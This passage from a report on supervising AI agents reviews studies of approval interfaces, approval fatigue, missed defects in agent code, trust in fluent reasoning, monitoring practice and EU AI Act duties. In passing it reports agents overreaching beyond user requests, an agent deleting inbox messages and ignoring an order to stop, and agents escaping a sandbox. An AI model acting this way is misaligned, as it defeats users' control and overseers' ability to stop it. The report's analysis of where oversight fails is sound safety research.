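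Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The first interface showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original restriction and a log of every event in order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but showed how they were connected. For example, text just above the buttons explained that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows.

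| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also more than doubled the time they took. The benefit of connecting the facts is less certain. After adjustment, people were estimated to approve unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the connected version than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

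These volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a real reviewer would. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, a reviewer who still refused 14% of harmless requests would block about 187 of them for each unsafe one stopped. Few people would keep refusing that many for long, and a reviewer who refused fewer would probably also miss more unsafe requests.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 US residents who don't work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

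One group decided whether to allow each action and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, taking about eight seconds per decision. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, and blocked 53.9%. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, so people in this group approved every overreaching action that went ahead, even though the model had caught them all.

A third group first wrote a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but the study can't show this. Yan also added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may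 have differed in other ways.

Participants may have wanted some of the overreaching actions. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to confirm a flight, and nobody had real money or messages at stake. But even excluding the phone call, the first group approved 32% of the overreaching actions and the second approved 40%. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, including the group that blocked the least.

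### Approval fatigue

Participants in these experiments answered at most 18 prompts, while a developer using a coding agent may face hundreds in one session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. People file reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often approvals fail.

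In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. According to the study, repeated approval may come from fatigue or habit rather than growing trust. Fatigue or habit could also explain Anthropic's finding that experienced users more often let Claude Code run without approvals. A tool that learned a user's preferences from past approvals could also learn what that person approves when tired.

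One response is to prompt people less often, and Yan's results give this some support. The second group answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked nearly as much overreach as the first. But the session was too short to show whether fewer prompts would keep people careful over a working day.

### Checking finished work

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers do more than approve individual actions. They also set limits beforehand, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. They sometimes took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

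Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how that shortcut can fail. They gave six programming tasks and a coding agent to 36 people with at least basic Python skills. In two tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, so a manager couldn't use it to decide which work needed further review. Time spent was more informative. Tasks took 10.8 minutes when the defect was fixed and 5.8 minutes when it was missed, though part of the difference is the time it takes to make a repair.

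A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the checks had failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one flawless task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for anyone supervising an agent that usually succeeds.

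Feedback may help more. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice could explain some of the improvement. An operator could still plant known defects for reviewers and then show them what they missed, as developers can plant bad runs to test a monitor.

Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. An operator should therefore probably choose reviewers who know the work, even if they have used agents less.

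The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but found no reliable sign that a participant was about to miss a defect. Participants who fixed the defect did spend more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43% for the others), perhaps because they were reading. A dashboard that counts clicks as a sign of careful review could therefore favour reviewers who miss defects.

### A faster interface that raised false confidence

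Better displays can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary trace. On a question about the savings from annual aquarium passes, the participant and the agent together answered incorrectly in 10 of 12 attempts.

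The final interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant text or screenshot. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with it, down from 271. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary trace, a difference of two answers out of 48. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6.

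The green check marks beside the requirements may be part of the reason. They followed the agent's reasoning, so a requirement still got a check mark when that reasoning wrongly counted it as met. Hossain and colleagues built their connected view on a separate record of the agent's tool calls, and participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with this view than with the plain log. The two studies used different people and tasks, but it seems sensible to base a summary on evidence the agent didn't write.

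That evidence can still be incomplete. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw statements that the researchers assumed were correct. In a separate test, the software that finds violations detected 89.2% of 120 unsafe requests. At that rate, about one unsafe request in nine would reach the reviewer without the right information in live use.

### Trusting fluent reasoning

An operator who can read an agent's chain of thought still has to notice the errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 crowd workers each read one model's explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. The researchers had planted an error in many of the explanations.

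| Explanation | Readers who flagged an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing a necessary step | 39.4% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% |
| Contains an invented detail | 66.3% |

Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", reduced the odds that a reader flagged an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but didn't change how much people said they trusted the model. Readers who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to flag a problem. Similarly, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

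Participants' difficulty in spotting missing steps is the most worrying result for oversight, because an agent's chain of thought can look sensible while leaving out the real reason for an action. Using a model to check the reasoning may not solve this, since the models Park and colleagues tested were also much worse at spotting omissions than other errors. However, moral judgements about pictures are very different from agent traces, and each participant saw only one explanation, whereas someone who reads traces every day might learn what they usually contain and notice when something is missing.

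*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested human supervision of a web agent on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator. Hossain and colleagues, summarising research on this kind of supervision, report that it helps people avoid manipulation but also narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

### What practitioners report

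None of these experiments tested on-call staff who answer alerts from many agents at once. NIST AI 800-4, a review by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, comes closer to covering this group. Its three workshops, held in April and May 2025, included staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts from universities and industry.

The review sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it (human factors), whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Reading an agent's intent is split between human factors, which includes transparency, and security, which includes deceptive behaviour.

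Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. They found little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time, or on how users' behaviour changes as they get used to a system. Requests for feedback can become another burden that users ignore.

Workshop attendees described difficulty logging systems whose parts run on different machines. Anyone reviewing an incident may then first have to work out which records belong together. Attendees also lacked trusted guidance on what to monitor and, in some cases, on what to do once a tool had found an anomaly. OpenAI's responders also lacked guidance on what to do after finding an anomaly on 27 June. The workshops can't show how common these difficulties are, because the attendees weren't chosen to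 be a representative sample. The workshops also took place more than a year before the incidents at OpenAI.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources, 57 of them from outside academic publishing. They found that software does much of the observing and problem detection, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report tests in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from non-academic sources and vendors' claims. Operators choosing a monitoring product will therefore often have to measure its error rates themselves.

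### What agent products disclose

Buyers may not be able to find out what safety measures a product has. In the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety-related fields contain no public information. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 64% of safety information is missing for browser agents, 63% for enterprise agents and 43% for chat agents.

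Browser agents combine this lack of information with high autonomy. The AI Agent Index places them at autonomy levels 4–5, with few ways to intervene during a run, and places chat agents at levels 1–3. Enterprise agents can rise from levels 1–2 during design to levels 3–5 after deployment, so the controls a buyer sees during setup may not be the ones that matter later.

An empty field in the AI Agent Index doesn't prove that a product lacks a control. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, according to the index's website. Of the 30 responses sought, only four included substantive comments. The sample consists of prominent agents, so it doesn't cover the many that companies build for their own use.

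### The EU's duties on logs and human oversight

The EU AI Act requires some of these controls, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. A system that assesses whether a person should get a loan would qualify, but one that reconciles invoices probably wouldn't. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it and roughly corresponds to the operator.

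| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records relevant events throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained, competent people with authority to oversee the system, monitor its use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

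These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A six-month minimum for keeping logs would have covered the roughly eight weeks OpenAI took to notice its agent's access to the Medicare portal, but not all of the eleven months in which Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off on contractor platforms. Article 12 also does not specify most of what the logs must contain. A trace of tool calls might satisfy it without recording why the agent made them.

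Article 14 is more demanding, requiring that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The user studies suggest that awareness isn't enough. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the checks were limited, but the participants still missed most of the silent defects.

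A stop button has a similar weakness, because someone has to realise in time that it is needed. The invoice agent downloaded the statement four seconds after logging in, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to judge one request with the best interface. For fast or irreversible actions, the system has to wait for the person. It also has to follow instructions to wait or stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

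A provider could therefore build every control that Article 14 lists, and its overseers could still miss most problems. The provider would get much better evidence that oversight is effective by testing the controls with the people who will use them, on cases that include planted errors.

### Monitor more, monitor by risk, or restrict access

The weak results for human reviewers intensify a dispute over where operators should focus their effort. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, argues for automated monitors that follow an agent's behaviour in real time and either halt the run or pass it to a person. It says an agent's actions can cause harm directly, so a review afterwards may come too late.

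Srikumar and Nguyen agree that real-time monitoring is needed but doubt that most companies can monitor everything. A bank that recorded every model call, reasoning step and tool call would face impractical costs, and the data may be split among several companies. More alerts also require more reviewers. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout.

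They propose monitoring agents according to risk, so an agent that checks loan applications would get closer attention than one that summarises meetings. This directs scarce reviewers to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the workshops and literature review, still lists whether monitoring should depend on risk as an open question.

The risk is hard to know in advance. OpenAI used its reasoning monitors mainly on internal coding work, but the Hugging Face attack came from research runs. The invoice agent's task would also look low-risk to anyone who didn't know that an old script contained a login for the archive. Ranking agents by what they can reach, including by accident, would be safer than ranking them by their assigned tasks.

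Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where companies cut costs by logging perhaps one packet in 1,000. This works for attacks that produce a lot of traffic, but less well for agents, where the only sign of a problem can be a single login. An operator that recorded one run in 1,000 would most likely miss all 100 bad runs among 10 million. It could avoid this by keeping a basic trace of every run and sampling only the expensive content.

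Others would rather restrict what agents can reach, using sandboxes and limited permissions. Srikumar and Nguyen object that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted. This is partly right, but an operator can write a list of permitted systems from the task's requirements alone, which are often easier to identify than the ways the task might go wrong.

However, restrictions have failed in other ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, and nobody would have known without monitoring. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that did more than they were asked to while staying within their permissions. A file sent to an approved auditor can comply with every access rule and still contain data the user wanted to keep private.

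Hossain and colleagues tested a combination of the two approaches. Their software tracked which data had gone into each file and blocked any action that broke the user's restriction or that it lacked the evidence to judge. For one agent, this cut the share of cases where an unsafe action took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, though slightly less harmless work got done. By comparison, people using the best interface approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, though in a different test. Automatic blocking looks like the better choice where an operator can state the rule precisely, and it would leave reviewers with fewer decisions and more time for each.
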